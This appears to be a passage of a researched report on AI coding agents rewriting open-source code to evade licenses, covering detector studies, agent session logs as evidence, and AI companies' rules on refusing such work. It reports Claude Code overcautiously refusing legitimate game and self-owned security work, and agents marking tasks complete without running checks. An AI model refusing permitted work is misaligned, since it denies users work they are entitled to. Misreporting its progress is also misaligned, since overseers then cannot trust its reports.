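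| What the prompt asked for | Median similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| A line-level rewrite with new names and the same file layout | 64% |
| A different programming style within the same modules | 51% |
| A ground-up rearchitecture with files organized freely | 22% |

JPlag worked on the lighter rewrites. A high score is good evidence of copying, and a launderer who put in little effort would probably be caught. But each of these medians comes from only five runs on one project, and the results varied by agent. Gemini's rewrites scored between 8% and 22% under all three prompts. GPT's ground-up version scored 75%, apparently because it left some of the original files in place.

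Each project had five or six behavioural checks. Each check ran the original and the rewrite on the same input, such as an image, and tested whether their outputs matched within a fixed margin. A rewrite that passed them all was therefore tested on only those few cases.

In the other 54 runs, three agents each rewrote all six projects three times using the ground-up prompt. The researchers chose their own threshold of 25%, since there is no agreed one for whole projects. The median score was 12.6%, and 42 of the 54 rewrites fell below the threshold. Of these, 34 also passed the behavioural checks.

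| Project | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Agents whose three runs fell on both sides of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29.4% | 1 of 3 |
| Algo (private network setup) | 2.2% | 6.8% | 48.2% | 1 of 3 |
| AgenticSeek (local AI agent) | 5.7% | 14.0% | 28.3% | 1 of 3 |
| ChatTTS (speech generation) | 9.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 1 of 3 |
| PDFMathTranslate (document translation) | 4.8% | 11.1% | 19.0% | 0 of 3 |
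| Heretic (removing refusals from language models) | 5.5% | 26.0% | 80.4% | 3 of 3 |

The scores varied so much that a single score means little. Claude rewrote Algo three times from the same prompt and scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Across the 54 runs, differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance, the project for 14%, and the choice of agent for almost none. The rest came from particular pairings of agent and project. In 7 of the 18 pairings, repeated runs fell on both sides of the 25% threshold.

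These percentages are rough because each pairing had three runs. Some of the spread also came from flaws in the procedure, such as the agent failing to delete original files. That problem was worst on Heretic, but repetition still accounted for 52% of the variance even without Heretic.

This variation would let someone generate several rewrites and publish only the one with the lowest score. In every pairing, at least one of the three runs scored 17.2% or less. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions the agent produced and how the publisher chose among them.

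Rewrites of different projects, which are unrelated code, scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own original. The score of about 1.3% cited for chardet is in the same range, so it is consistent with either an independent program or a rewrite made with the old code open. However, five of the six projects mostly call machine-learning libraries, whereas chardet's value lies in its own algorithms, so a rewrite of a program like chardet might score differently.

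### Comparing rewrites with independent programs

A rewrite might leave traces besides token runs. Moumoula and colleagues also looked at which outside libraries each program imported, and at a "fingerprint" of distinctive details such as text strings, numbers and configuration settings. The ground-up rewrites kept 54% of the original's imports and 48% of its fingerprint, while unrelated projects contained only 10% and 13%.

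Most of that overlap comes from the task, so it is weaker evidence of origin than it looks. One of the researchers wrote independent programs for the same tasks, and on average they contained 54% of the original's imports, the same share as the rewrites. With a slightly different version of the fingerprint, the shares were 50% for the independent programs and 45% for the rewrites. Anyone who writes a face-swapping program will need much the same image libraries and refer to the same models. A court would filter out such details under Altai. A detector that has been tested only against unrelated projects hasn't been shown to distinguish a rewrite from an independent program for the same task.

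Researchers often measure how well a score separates two groups with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Suppose a detector compares programs with the original and gives three rewrites scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two independent programs 0.7 and 0.5. The rewrite scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a rewrite and an independent program, so the AUROC is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A perfect detector would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5.

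Imports had an AUROC of 0.45 and the fingerprint 0.40, so neither did better than guessing. But with only six independent programs, the estimates are very imprecise, and the plausible range for the fingerprint is 0.15 to 0.67.

The independent programs are the weakest part of the study. Their author had read the originals and may have carried details over from memory, which would make the rewrites look less distinctive than they are. The author also added code to all six programs after seeing the first results. On Deep-Live-Cam, the added code changed which group kept more of the fingerprint.

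Algo is an exception, because its rewrites kept 49% of the fingerprint and the independent version kept only 18%. The independent version left out a large part of Algo, but the rewrites still kept more when the researchers compared only the part that both covered. Some projects may contain enough arbitrary detail to make a rewrite recognizable.

### Launder-Bench and the difference between ranking and proof

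Hu and colleagues tested detectors on a larger scale, using rewrites of 282 real projects (199 in Python and 83 in Java). Unlike the agents in the Moumoula study, theirs could not see the source. Some rewrites stayed in the original language and others moved to JavaScript.

Launder-Bench has two tasks. In the pairwise task, a detector scores two repositories on whether they share a source. It is tested on 1,128 derived pairs and on independent projects from the same field. In each of the 229 attribution tasks, the detector gets a rewrite and 20 candidates, one of which is the true source, and has to pick the source or abstain.

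The best detector that covered the whole benchmark was UniXcoder, a neural network that turns code into lists of numbers that can be compared. Its AUROC on the pairwise task was 0.66, close to the toy example above. Methods based on words and characters did no better than chance. One of them, which measures how many distinct tokens two repositories share, had an AUROC of 0.29, so it usually rated independent projects as closer to the source than the real rewrites.

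On the attribution task, UniXcoder ranked the true source first 22% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. But some source always ranks first, even if the true one is missing. Hu and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each source, which they call a reference band. It is the source's highest score against any of a small set of projects from the same field that appear to be independent of it.

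For example, suppose five people have written bicycle rental programs without seeing Maya's, and the closest scores 0.86 against hers. A rewrite of Maya's program scores 0.83 against the original and lower against the other 19 candidates, so the detector ranks the right source first. But 0.83 is below the reference band of 0.86, the score an independently written program reached, so it is poor evidence of copying.

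UniXcoder both ranked the true source first and cleared the band in only 1% of cases. The best result for any detector that covered the whole benchmark was 2%. In a real case, CodeBERT, another neural network, gave a rewrite of the Python cryptography library jwcrypto a score of 0.9956. Although high, this score did not clear the band, which was 0.9958.

The band is a demanding standard because one unusually similar neighbour can raise it a lot, but lowering it produces more false positives. When Hu and colleagues removed the closest neighbour for one detector, it recognized 71 of 417 rewrites instead of 46, but wrongly flagged 354 of 2,037 independent pairs instead of 255. On rewrites from Java to Java, the easiest kind to detect, another neural network recognized half of the true pairs and wrongly flagged 24% of the independent ones, so a license owner who relied on it would accuse many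 innocent developers.

Hu and colleagues also removed the true source from 20 attribution cases. CodeBERT wrongly attributed the code to another project in five of them, and UniXcoder did so in two.

A search across all public code would probably be harder than the benchmark. In a separate test where the other candidates were drawn at random, UniXcoder ranked the true source first 42% of the time among 20 candidates but only 7% among 1,382.

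A rewrite qualified for the benchmark if it reproduced at least half of the expected outputs in a finite set of tests. Only 62% of the rewrites reproduced all of them, so some are incomplete replacements. Hu and colleagues screened the comparison projects for copying but couldn't certify that they were independent. They also caution that a better detector may exist. A human expert might find something these tools overlook, such as a bug that both programs share for no good reason.

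### Is the session record better evidence?

Moumoula and colleagues conclude that evidence about how an agent worked is more useful than evidence about the code it produced. In their study, only the session record showed that the agent had the original. The chardet case supports this conclusion, since a JPlag score could not have shown that Claude's subagents had read universaldetector.py.

A cryptographic signature can prove who submitted a file, and a watermark can show that a particular model wrote it, but *TrajMark* (2026) points out that both are evidence of what somebody produced, not how they produced it. A search of the Launder-Bench rewrites didn't find even a visible label such as "AI-generated".

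But the record is good evidence only if it is complete and unaltered, and ordinary logs are not reliably either. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found several problems that matter for provenance.

Related work is often spread across sessions. When one session reused files from another, the median gap was 8.8 days. One agent could therefore write a specification from the original code one week, and another could use that specification to write the new program the next. The second session's log would show no sign of laundering, so an auditor would have to know about the first session to trace the specification to the original.

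An agent's report doesn't prove what it did. Agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, but for 186 of them they ran no test or other check between the edit and the mark. Similarly, an agent's statement that it never consulted the original has to be checked against a log of the files it opened. The log also has to record whether each action succeeded. A log of requests alone could lead a reader to think that Claude's subagent had listed the old chardet files on the first day, when Blanchard had blocked the attempt.

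People also have good reasons to keep their logs private. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. Their own prototype avoids exposing such strings by leaving out all messages and file contents, but without the prompts, nobody could tell whether a user had dictated the old program's design.

A summary of a session log is a poor substitute for the full log. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries shortened or obscured the agent's actual decisions.

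Tampering is easier to deal with. In the prototype, each entry carries a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry invalidates every later code. This protects against a careless edit, but a user who controls the whole file could recompute the chain or leave out a session. To guard against that, an outside party would have to sign or timestamp the record as it grows. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software vendor JFrog, propose signed records that link each session to the code it produced. They acknowledge that no widely adopted standard for agent provenance exists yet.

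The session record is therefore much better evidence that an agent read the original than that it didn't. A clean log from someone with a motive to hide things may prove little, because they may not have disclosed every session. Good records mainly help honest developers prove their case. They help against a determined launderer only if somebody else, such as the agent's provider, keeps a copy that the user can't edit.

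Even a complete record can't show what the model learned in training. An owner who uses the record to prove access must still show substantial similarity.

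## What do published rules tell an agent to do?

An agent has to decide what to do while its user waits, without the months an auditor can spend studying a rewrite. The rules that AI companies publish for their models and customers mostly forbid lawbreaking or infringement in general terms. Those rules don't settle whether an agent should rewrite an LGPL library for release under the MIT license, because the agent and its user may not know whether the result would infringe. In autumn 2026 Anthropic tried a more specific rule, for video games, and loosened it within two weeks.

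### The order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and the newest version dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

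In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions on five levels, and the current roles follow the same order. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Level | Who sets it | What it might contain in a rewriting task |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI; nobody can override it | Do not break the law |
| System | OpenAI; developers and users cannot override it | A limit that applies to one OpenAI product |
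| Developer | The company that built the coding tool | "Never edit license files" |
| User | The person giving the task | "Port this library to Rust" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | How heavily to comment the code |

A company that runs its own coding tool can therefore protect attribution notices with one line of developer instructions, which overrides an engineer's request to delete them. If the company instead tells the agent to strip the notices, only root-level or system-level instructions can override that.

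A license file has no authority in this ranking, because the 2025 version gives none to quoted text or tool output, which includes any file the agent opens. This protects users from hidden commands, such as a web page that tells the agent to email out their passwords. But a header that reads "do not remove this notice" also reaches the agent through a tool. The sensible reading is that the header is evidence of a duty that binds the user, though not an order to the agent. An open source project's rule on AI contributions would have the same status, unless the user or developer tells the agent to follow it.

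Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should do a task unless a higher-priority instruction forbids it. OpenAI wanted models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer. An agent that refused to do a lawful port because it disliked the user's choice of license would violate the Model Spec.

### Lawfulness and creators' rights

OpenAI's root rules require models to avoid behaviour that could violate laws. This requirement covers some kinds of laundering better than others. An agent that strips the notices from MIT-licensed code before a release is helping with something unlawful, but relicensing a rewrite is unlawful only if the new code is a derivative work. Copying a product when a trial agreement forbids it is a breach of contract, which many people wouldn't call breaking the law. Hiding AI authorship from an open source project usually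 violates only the project's own rules.

Taken literally, "could" would rule out almost every rewrite of somebody else's program, because almost any of them might infringe. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, since it wrote in the same document that it imposes root rules only where it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models.

Versions of the Model Spec from 2024 and 2025 also had a rule that the model should respect creators' work and intellectual property rights while still trying to help the user. Its examples concerned lyrics and other writing, not software. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the substance of the rule probably hasn't changed.

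Examples about lyrics are only partly useful for code. Writing a new song in a musician's style is roughly like writing a new program that does the same job as an existing one, and reciting the song is like pasting in the source. The requests that cause trouble fall between these two, because the agent reorganizes the whole work while consulting the original. A closer literary comparison would be a translated novel with its chapters rearranged.

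Some of the values in the new version are more helpful. Newsroom America reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, so an agent that opened the old source shouldn't tell its user that it worked without that source. It is less clear what the agent should do if the user asks it to write that claim in the project's README, because the claim is about the agent's conduct but will appear under the user's name.

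Minimizing harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and an author's loss of credit is easy to foresee. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. An agent porting code could follow that guidance by mentioning that the new version omits the original's NOTICE file.

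Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That criticism applies strongly here. An example in which a user wants a copyleft library released under the MIT license, but hasn't said who wrote it, would teach an agent more than another sentence about respecting creators.

### Who pays if the code infringes

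OpenAI's service terms deal with the customer's legal costs rather than the model's conduct. In November 2023 OpenAI promised to indemnify its business customers, meaning that it would defend them and cover the costs if someone sued over the model's output. The promise did not apply in several situations that can easily arise in a rewrite:

- The customer knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe.
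- The customer had no right to use the input that produced the output.
- The customer ignored or switched off OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features.
- The customer modified the output or combined it with other products.

A business that used an agent to port leaked source code, as someone did with Claude Code's, would lose its protection because of the input alone. A business relicensing a public LGPL library has the right to use the input, since the license allows private copying and modification. But if the original author had already objected, as Pilgrim did over chardet, the business could hardly deny that it should have known about the risk. The exclusion for modified or combined output is the broadest, because programmers nearly always edit code and combine it with other code before shipping it.

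These terms give a user good reason to be careful, but they don't require anything of the agent, which may have no information about whether its user has a business contract.

### What the profession asks of programmers

Care, another of OpenAI's five values, includes following relevant professional norms. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, sets out such norms for programmers in its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct. It adopted the current version in 2018.

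Under Principle 1.5 of the ACM Code of Ethics, computing professionals should credit the creators of ideas, inventions and other work, and respect copyrights, patents, trade secrets and license agreements. The duty to give credit goes beyond copyright law, so even a programmer who rebuilds a library in a proper clean room should acknowledge where the ideas came from. The principle also covers contracts and trade secrets, which a rule against copyright infringement would not.

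Under the same principle, the public good requires some exceptions to a creator's control, and professionals should not unduly oppose reasonable uses of their work. Pilgrim could cite the part about licenses against Blanchard, who could cite the part about reasonable uses in reply.

Principle 2.3 of the ACM code lets professionals break a rule if they have a compelling ethical justification and accept responsibility for the consequences. An AI company would probably not want its agent to use that exception on its own initiative, since an agent can't accept responsibility in the way a person can. The ACM can discipline its members but not a model. The code is most useful to an agent as a description of how a conscientious programmer would handle the same request.

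### Anthropic's rule against recreating games

In October 2026 Anthropic went beyond a general ban on infringement and told its coding agent not to clone games. Bhutia's *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* describes the surge of fan projects before the change, many of them made with Claude. ArkWeb, for example, combined two commercial games so that players could swing through Batman's Gotham as Spider-Man. Other projects made World of Warcraft and Grand Theft Auto: Vice City playable in a web browser.

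Anthropic employee Addy Osmani posted the company's confirmation on X on 30 October. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reproduces the post. Osmani wrote that Anthropic had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. They applied to Opus 5.5 and were meant to steer it away from recreating "someone else's specific game". He explained that using Claude to infringe intellectual property is against Anthropic's usage policy. Requests for original games, games in an established genre, and games built from the user's own designs and assets were meant to keep working.

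The wording of the two sentences comes from a user on X, not from Anthropic. As Bhutia quotes it, the model should not build "a recreation of a specific existing game", even if the game has a new name or the user calls it original. The part about names applies directly to laundering, because a new title hides where a game came from without changing the game.

The wording reported on X is broader than Osmani's description, because it covers any existing game and he referred only to someone else's. If a studio wants to port its own ten-year-old game, one part of the rule forbids the work because it recreates an existing game. Another part allows it because the designs and assets are the studio's own, so the model has to work out which part applies.

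The rule also goes further than the usage policy Osmani cited, because recreating a game doesn't always infringe. In Tetris Holding v. Xio (2012), a federal court in New Jersey held that anyone may use the rules of Tetris, but that Xio's version infringed by copying the game's expression, such as the style of the pieces and the dimensions of the playing field. A recreation with the same rules and entirely new art might therefore be lawful, but under the rule the agent should still decline to build it.

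The rule covers only games. It would not have stopped ArtCraft's developer, who reportedly used the same model, Opus 5.5, to imitate seven Adobe programs. It also wouldn't stop anyone from relicensing a copyleft library.

Anthropic gained a rule that a model can apply. Claude can usually recognize a request to copy a particular game, but it can't predict how a court would compare the copy with the original.

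### What developers say the rule blocked

Leong reports that some game developers had requests refused on their own projects before anyone outside Anthropic knew about the new instructions. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the most detailed complaint, a GitHub issue from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who builds personalized digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. The developer wrote that Claude Code began receiving the instruction around 27 October and now refused the commissioned work. They objected that a blanket rule about games can't distinguish piracy from professional work for a game's owner.

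If the clients "own" the wargames in the sense of holding the rights, they can authorize a digital version, and the refusal was a mistake. If they only own boxed copies, they generally can't authorize someone to adapt the protected parts. One commenter on the issue similarly argued that only a commission from the rights holders would distinguish this work from other reverse-engineered ports. Even if the clients do hold the rights, the reported exception fits poorly, because it covers the user's own designs and a contractor is working from a client's.

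According to the developer, Claude kept doing the work after the instruction arrived and stopped only after they asked it to check whether the rule affected their projects. It then refused in new sessions on the same code. Another commenter suggested that new sessions repeated the refusal because the project's memory or Git history now contained it. If so, Claude gave opposite answers about the same project under the same rule, depending on what it had read beforehand.

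The developer also wrote that Anthropic's support bot had told them the policy covered every customer without exception. This is a user's account of an automated reply, and Osmani's post suggests that exceptions may be possible, since he invited people to contact him if Claude refused to work on something that was theirs. The developer's support tickets later went to human staff, and the developer filed an appeal.

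Anthropic soon acknowledged that some refusals had been wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*, published on 5 November, quotes Osmani as writing that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". Under the updated rule, when a user asks Claude to copy a game, Claude offers to build an original one in the same genre. This works for a user who wanted any kart-racing game, but not for a client who commissioned a digital version of a particular wargame.

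The agent accepts original work at least sometimes. Salge (2026) reports in *Escape from Earth* that, after reading about the ban, he gave Opus 5.5 a three-page game concept he had written in 2005. It built a playable version in 17 minutes and two later versions in another 10 and 30 minutes. This shows that Anthropic hadn't blocked games altogether, but one user's experience with a plainly original design doesn't show how the agent handles borderline projects. The GitHub complaints are biased toward problems, because developers whose projects went smoothly had no reason to open an issue.

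### Reverse-engineering blocks and account bans

Developers reported another kind of refusal at about the same time. Constantin describes Claude Code's cybersecurity safeguards flagging anti-cheat code for one developer's game and a security review that another developer wanted for their own game. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* adds that users found Opus 5.5 blocking reverse-engineering tasks. These are all users' accounts, and Osmani's statement about games doesn't explain them.

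Constantin notes that the two kinds of refusal may have started together by coincidence. They probably have separate causes. The game rule is an instruction that the model reads and interprets. The security blocks may come from classifiers, separate programs that scan requests or answers for signs of danger. Taking a compiled program apart is a common step in finding a weakness to attack, so a classifier could flag it no matter who owns the program.

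A security block can therefore stop some laundering by accident, such as decompiling a rival's product to copy its design. But it would also stop a user who needs to decompile a program for compatibility, which Sega v. Accolade and the EU Software Directive both allow under certain conditions.

The remedies differ as well. Anthropic's changelog mentions its Cyber Verification Program in connection with the security blocks. The owner of Conflict Simulations asked for a similar way to verify professional game work. That would require Anthropic to check who holds the rights to a game, rather than whether a customer is a genuine security researcher.

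OpenAI banned some users of its agent Codex, but an OpenAI engineer called the bans mostly accidental. A ban made by mistake doesn't show how OpenAI wants Codex to treat copied code.

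## What are the arguments for and against refusal?

Most people who argued about chardet and Malus focused on what a developer may do, and few addressed the separate question of whether an agent should refuse to help. Some of their arguments, if correct, imply that agents should never reimplement other people's software, while others imply only that agents shouldn't lie about where code came from.

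### Would the agent be taking part in a wrong?

Mark Pilgrim's objection to chardet 7.0 supplies half of the simplest argument for refusal:

1. Anyone who distributes a modified version of an LGPL library must keep it under the LGPL.
2. A rewrite by people who know the original well is a modified version.
3. An agent that writes the new code helps its user break the license.
4. An agent should refuse to help people break licenses.

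Pilgrim asserted the first two and asked the maintainers to restore the old license. A supporter of refusal has to add the other two.

The second premise is the weak one, because nobody had identified protected expression that survived in chardet 7.0.0. Richard Fontana, in a comment that Willison reposted, added that nobody had offered another workable theory of how it violates the license. Armin Ronacher, a Python developer, goes further in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* (2026). He holds that if you throw away all the code and start again, "it's a new ship", even if it behaves the same and keeps the name. He calls himself very biased, because he had wanted chardet off the LGPL for years and has started his own replacement for readline, a GPL library. He also believed that Blanchard had pointed Claude only at the interface and the tests, but the logs don't support this.

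In *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, Luka Kladaric replies to Ronacher that a low similarity score only shows that "the laundering was effective". He is right that the score doesn't prove independence, but it doesn't prove laundering either. If a low score counted as evidence of guilt, an honest developer could never clear their name.

Laundering might be a moral wrong rather than a legal one. Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, took roughly this view in comments on chardet's issue tracker that Kladaric quotes. He said that courts had so far looked for literal copying, which AI mostly doesn't do, and concluded that "the wrong side may have won, but they won". He didn't recommend that companies reject an AI-written program over legal risk if someone had verified that it wasn't very similar to other works.

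Whether laundering code wrongs its author may depend on how we view copyright. In *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick* (2026), a talk at the open source conference FOSDEM, Malus's creators Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan contrasted Britain's first copyright law, an economic tool meant to break up publishers' monopolies, with the French view of copyright as a moral right that authors earn through their work. They asked the audience which view they took of open source. On the economic view, an author has no complaint if nobody copied their protected expression, but on the moral view, the author may still deserve credit and perhaps some control.

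A rewrite can easily credit the people whose ideas it uses. Control over what a program does is a much bigger demand, and copyright law has rejected it since Baker v. Selden. An AI company shouldn't create that control through a model's default behaviour. The argument that an agent shouldn't take part in a wrong therefore supports refusing clear breaches, such as deleting a notice that the license requires, but it weakens as the new code becomes more independent of the original.

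### Should agents restore the cost of rewriting?

Another argument for refusal applies whether or not a particular rewrite infringes. Copyleft protects something valuable, and it worked because following the license took less effort than rewriting the code. Agents have removed that protection by making rewriting easy, so they should restore it by refusing.

Hatta gives the fullest account of the damage. He expects copyleft to fail gradually, and thinks that only the very largest systems will stay too complex to rewrite. He adds that most maintainers couldn't afford to sue a large vendor even if its rewrite infringed. 12 Grams of Carbon points to the effect on funding. MySQL, a widely used database, is free under a copyleft license, and companies can pay for a different license to avoid the copyleft terms. They have less reason to pay if an agent can write them a substitute.

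Ronacher agrees that copyleft depends on friction, but he welcomes the change because he thinks the GPL restricts sharing. His disagreement with Hatta is mostly about whether copyleft is worth protecting, and better evidence about agents won't settle that.

If this argument works, it supports refusing reimplementation itself. A flawless clean-room reimplementation hurts copyleft as much as a sloppy copy does, and arguably more, because the original author can't sue. Being honest about the process wouldn't reduce the harm.

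The best reply is that software authors never had a right to expect rewrites to stay slow and expensive. Blanchard made this point to 404 Media in *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, saying that the barrier to rewrites had been mainly time and money, not licenses. Owners of closed software relied on the same barrier. Neely (2026), in *When rebuilding software gets cheap*, argues that for two decades the cost of rebuilding, rather than the brand or the sales team, protected established products from competitors. If agents owe GPL authors the old level of protection, closed-software companies such as Adobe could claim it too.

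The harm may also be smaller than Hatta fears. Weinberg (2026) suggests that open source software could learn from open source hardware, whose designers have long shared their work without full intellectual property protection. Mike McQuaid, who develops the package manager Homebrew, strongly condemned the ethics of AI clean rooms to 404 Media, but he also gave a reason the rewrites may not replace the originals. He said a rewrite is a snapshot, with none of the original's maintenance and nobody watching for security flaws. That should protect large, active projects more than small utilities that rarely change.

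12 Grams of Carbon proposes that authors defend themselves by adding two lines, called the Ship of Theseus license, to their licenses. They state that using AI to produce functionally equivalent software creates a derivative work if the AI refers to the code, its documentation, its behaviour or any description of them. This is unlikely to work as a copyright rule, because a license can set conditions on acts that need the owner's permission but can't add to the list of those acts. Free software would also suffer if everyone adopted the idea, because a closed-source vendor could use the same wording to forbid anyone to use AI on a project like Wine. The main purpose of the clause is to put the author's intent on record, and an agent can at least learn from it that the author objects.

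### Does it matter that one policy covers everyone?

A programmer who accepts a dubious job affects one project, but a model's default applies to everybody who uses it. The company that sets the default should consider its total effect. If even a small share of requests to rewrite code are attempts at laundering, helping with all of them could harm thousands of authors.

Much of the law takes for granted how slowly people work, as the copyright specialist Meredith Rose, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told 404 Media. She thinks courts accepted clean rooms partly because they took so much labour, although she believes the automated version is still technically lawful. Ayrey and Nolan had an AI tool rewrite the book from Baker v. Selden, and they put the result on sale at Amazon. This took about ten minutes, most of which they spent arguing about the cover. They doubted that the Supreme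 Court would have ruled the same way if copying a book's ideas had been so quick.

But wrongful refusals add up too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents receive a million rewriting requests, of which 2% are laundering, and that a refusal rule blocks 90% of those but also 5% of the legitimate ones. The rule would stop 18,000 cases of laundering and block 49,000 legitimate requests. Anthropic met a version of this problem within days of its rule about games. Scale makes it more important to get the policy right, but it isn't a reason to favour refusal over help.

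### Tasks that need someone to believe a falsehood

Some requests work only if someone is deceived about the code. For example, a maintainer might accept a patch because they think a human wrote it, or a customer might rely on a notice that names the wrong author. Deceiving them is wrong whether or not any copyright in the code survives, so an agent should refuse to write the false statement.

Both sides of the debate over rewriting accept much of this. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, firmly defends AI reimplementation. But he excludes code that someone has mechanically translated or altered "just to look a bit different", and calls that a bad-faith manoeuvre.

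Disclosure matters even more to the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects and enforces copyleft. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, published in June 2026, call full disclosure of AI use "a moral imperative", because project leaders can't make good policy if they don't know which contributions AI helped with. The group wants contributors to name the model and its version in the commit log, briefly describe how it helped, and save their prompts and notes.

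The obvious objection is that people are allowed to keep many things private. A company selling a closed product doesn't owe the public a history of how it wrote the code, and some projects prohibit the credit lines that agents add. The argument therefore applies to false statements, and to silence only when someone is entitled to an answer, such as a project with a disclosure rule. It is still the most secure argument for refusal, because it doesn't depend on how courts decide the clean-room question and an agent usually knows what it has read in the current session. It gives no reason to refuse an honest reimplementation.

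The boundary can still be hard to find. Sanfilippo recommends giving an agent the original source and telling it to move as far from that code as possible. In another of his methods, an agent checks the result for violations and replaces them. An instruction to remove Maya's wording from a fee calculator because it belongs to her could produce the same file as an instruction to keep rearranging the program until JPlag's similarity score falls below 2%. In the first case the agent is doing what Altai's programmers did, while in the second it is manufacturing evidence.

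### Reimplementation built much of free software

Sanfilippo argues against refusal on the grounds that the law lets people reimplement what a program does and that free software grew out of this practice. An agent that refused such work would have refused to help build GNU and Linux.

In the 1980s and 1990s the GNU project rewrote the standard tools of UNIX, an operating system it didn't own. Sanfilippo writes that Richard Stallman, the project's founder, told contributors to work from what each tool did rather than from its source code, and to make their version recognizably different, for example by speeding it up or adding features. These differences improved the tools and would also help in a lawsuit. Sanfilippo thinks many contributors had probably seen UNIX code anyway. Linus Torvalds apparently hadn't when he wrote Linux, but he knew the source code of Minix, a teaching system under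 a restrictive license. Minix's author, Andrew Tanenbaum, criticized the design of Linux but didn't accuse Torvalds of infringement.

Later projects, including Wine, extended the practice to Microsoft's products. Samba lets other systems share files with Windows machines, and its developers worked out Microsoft's protocol largely by watching network traffic.

A critic can accept this history and still object that an agent with the original in its workspace isn't following Stallman's method. GNU's contributors also spent years on their tools, which limited how many programs anyone could replace. Sanfilippo says that AI's speed doesn't fundamentally change the process, and that small groups can now do to big companies what big companies could always afford to do to others.

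The history is a decisive argument against a flat ban, because nobody can tell at the start of a project whether it will become the next Samba, but it doesn't excuse a careless process. Sanfilippo's remark about small groups is a reason to like the results, though it would no longer be persuasive if large companies gained more from agents than their small rivals do.

### What the agent can't see

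An agent usually can't verify who owns the code or what the owners agreed to, so it will often accuse the wrong person if it refuses on suspicion. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* reports, for example, that at the end of October 2026 Claude Code stopped Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, from running checks on software he was developing himself.

But uncertainty doesn't justify going ahead without asking the user. An agent can read license headers and commit histories, and it knows what its user has said about the purpose of the work. Uncertainty about ownership is also irrelevant when a user asks for a false statement about something the agent did. The argument counts against refusing on weak evidence, but not against refusing because of what the agent knows.

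### Should an AI company enforce contested law?

If an AI company tells its agents to refuse clean-room rewrites before any court has ruled on them, it decides for its customers whether such rewrites are allowed, and they can't appeal that decision to a judge.

The company may also have its own reasons for refusing. Glyn Moody, who writes Walled Culture, expects all the big AI companies to start banning reverse engineering to head off criticism from industry and governments. Hatta calls AI rewriting a laundering machine, but he also worries about the power of the companies that supply it. He lists the chance that the vendor will "censor refactorings" among the dangers of relying on a remote coding assistant. He proposes making software's production verifiable, rather than having agents refuse.

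The free software organizations haven't asked for a quick verdict either. The Conservancy tells contributors not to jump to conclusions about whether AI systems are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft". Bradley Kuhn, who is leading its analysis of the chardet case, says the work will take a long time and commercial users should meanwhile call their lawyers. The Free Software Foundation's director rejects the idea that AI rewrites are clean, but the Foundation also dislikes suppliers' restrictions on use. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the Foundation considers licenses forbidding harmful uses of AI unethical and nonfree. That statement was about licenses, so it doesn't settle what the Foundation would think of an agent that refuses.

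The reply is that helping can also do lasting harm. Corbet expects many more people to strip licenses if chardet's change stands, and a later ruling won't bring back the users that authors lose in the meantime. Still, a court can hold a user who gets help to account, while a user who is wrongly refused can only complain to the company's support desk. Hatta's point about the cost of lawsuits makes this difference smaller but doesn't remove it.

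In *Law-Following AI*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for agents that obey the law. They argue that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and that an agent loyal to its user but indifferent to the law would be a dangerous henchman. They conclude that companies should design agents to be loyal only within the law and to refuse illegal actions.

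Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) add in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that law comes from legitimate institutions, and that its methods of interpretation could guide models through unclear cases. This partly answers the worry about private enforcement, since the company would be applying rules that legislatures and courts made.

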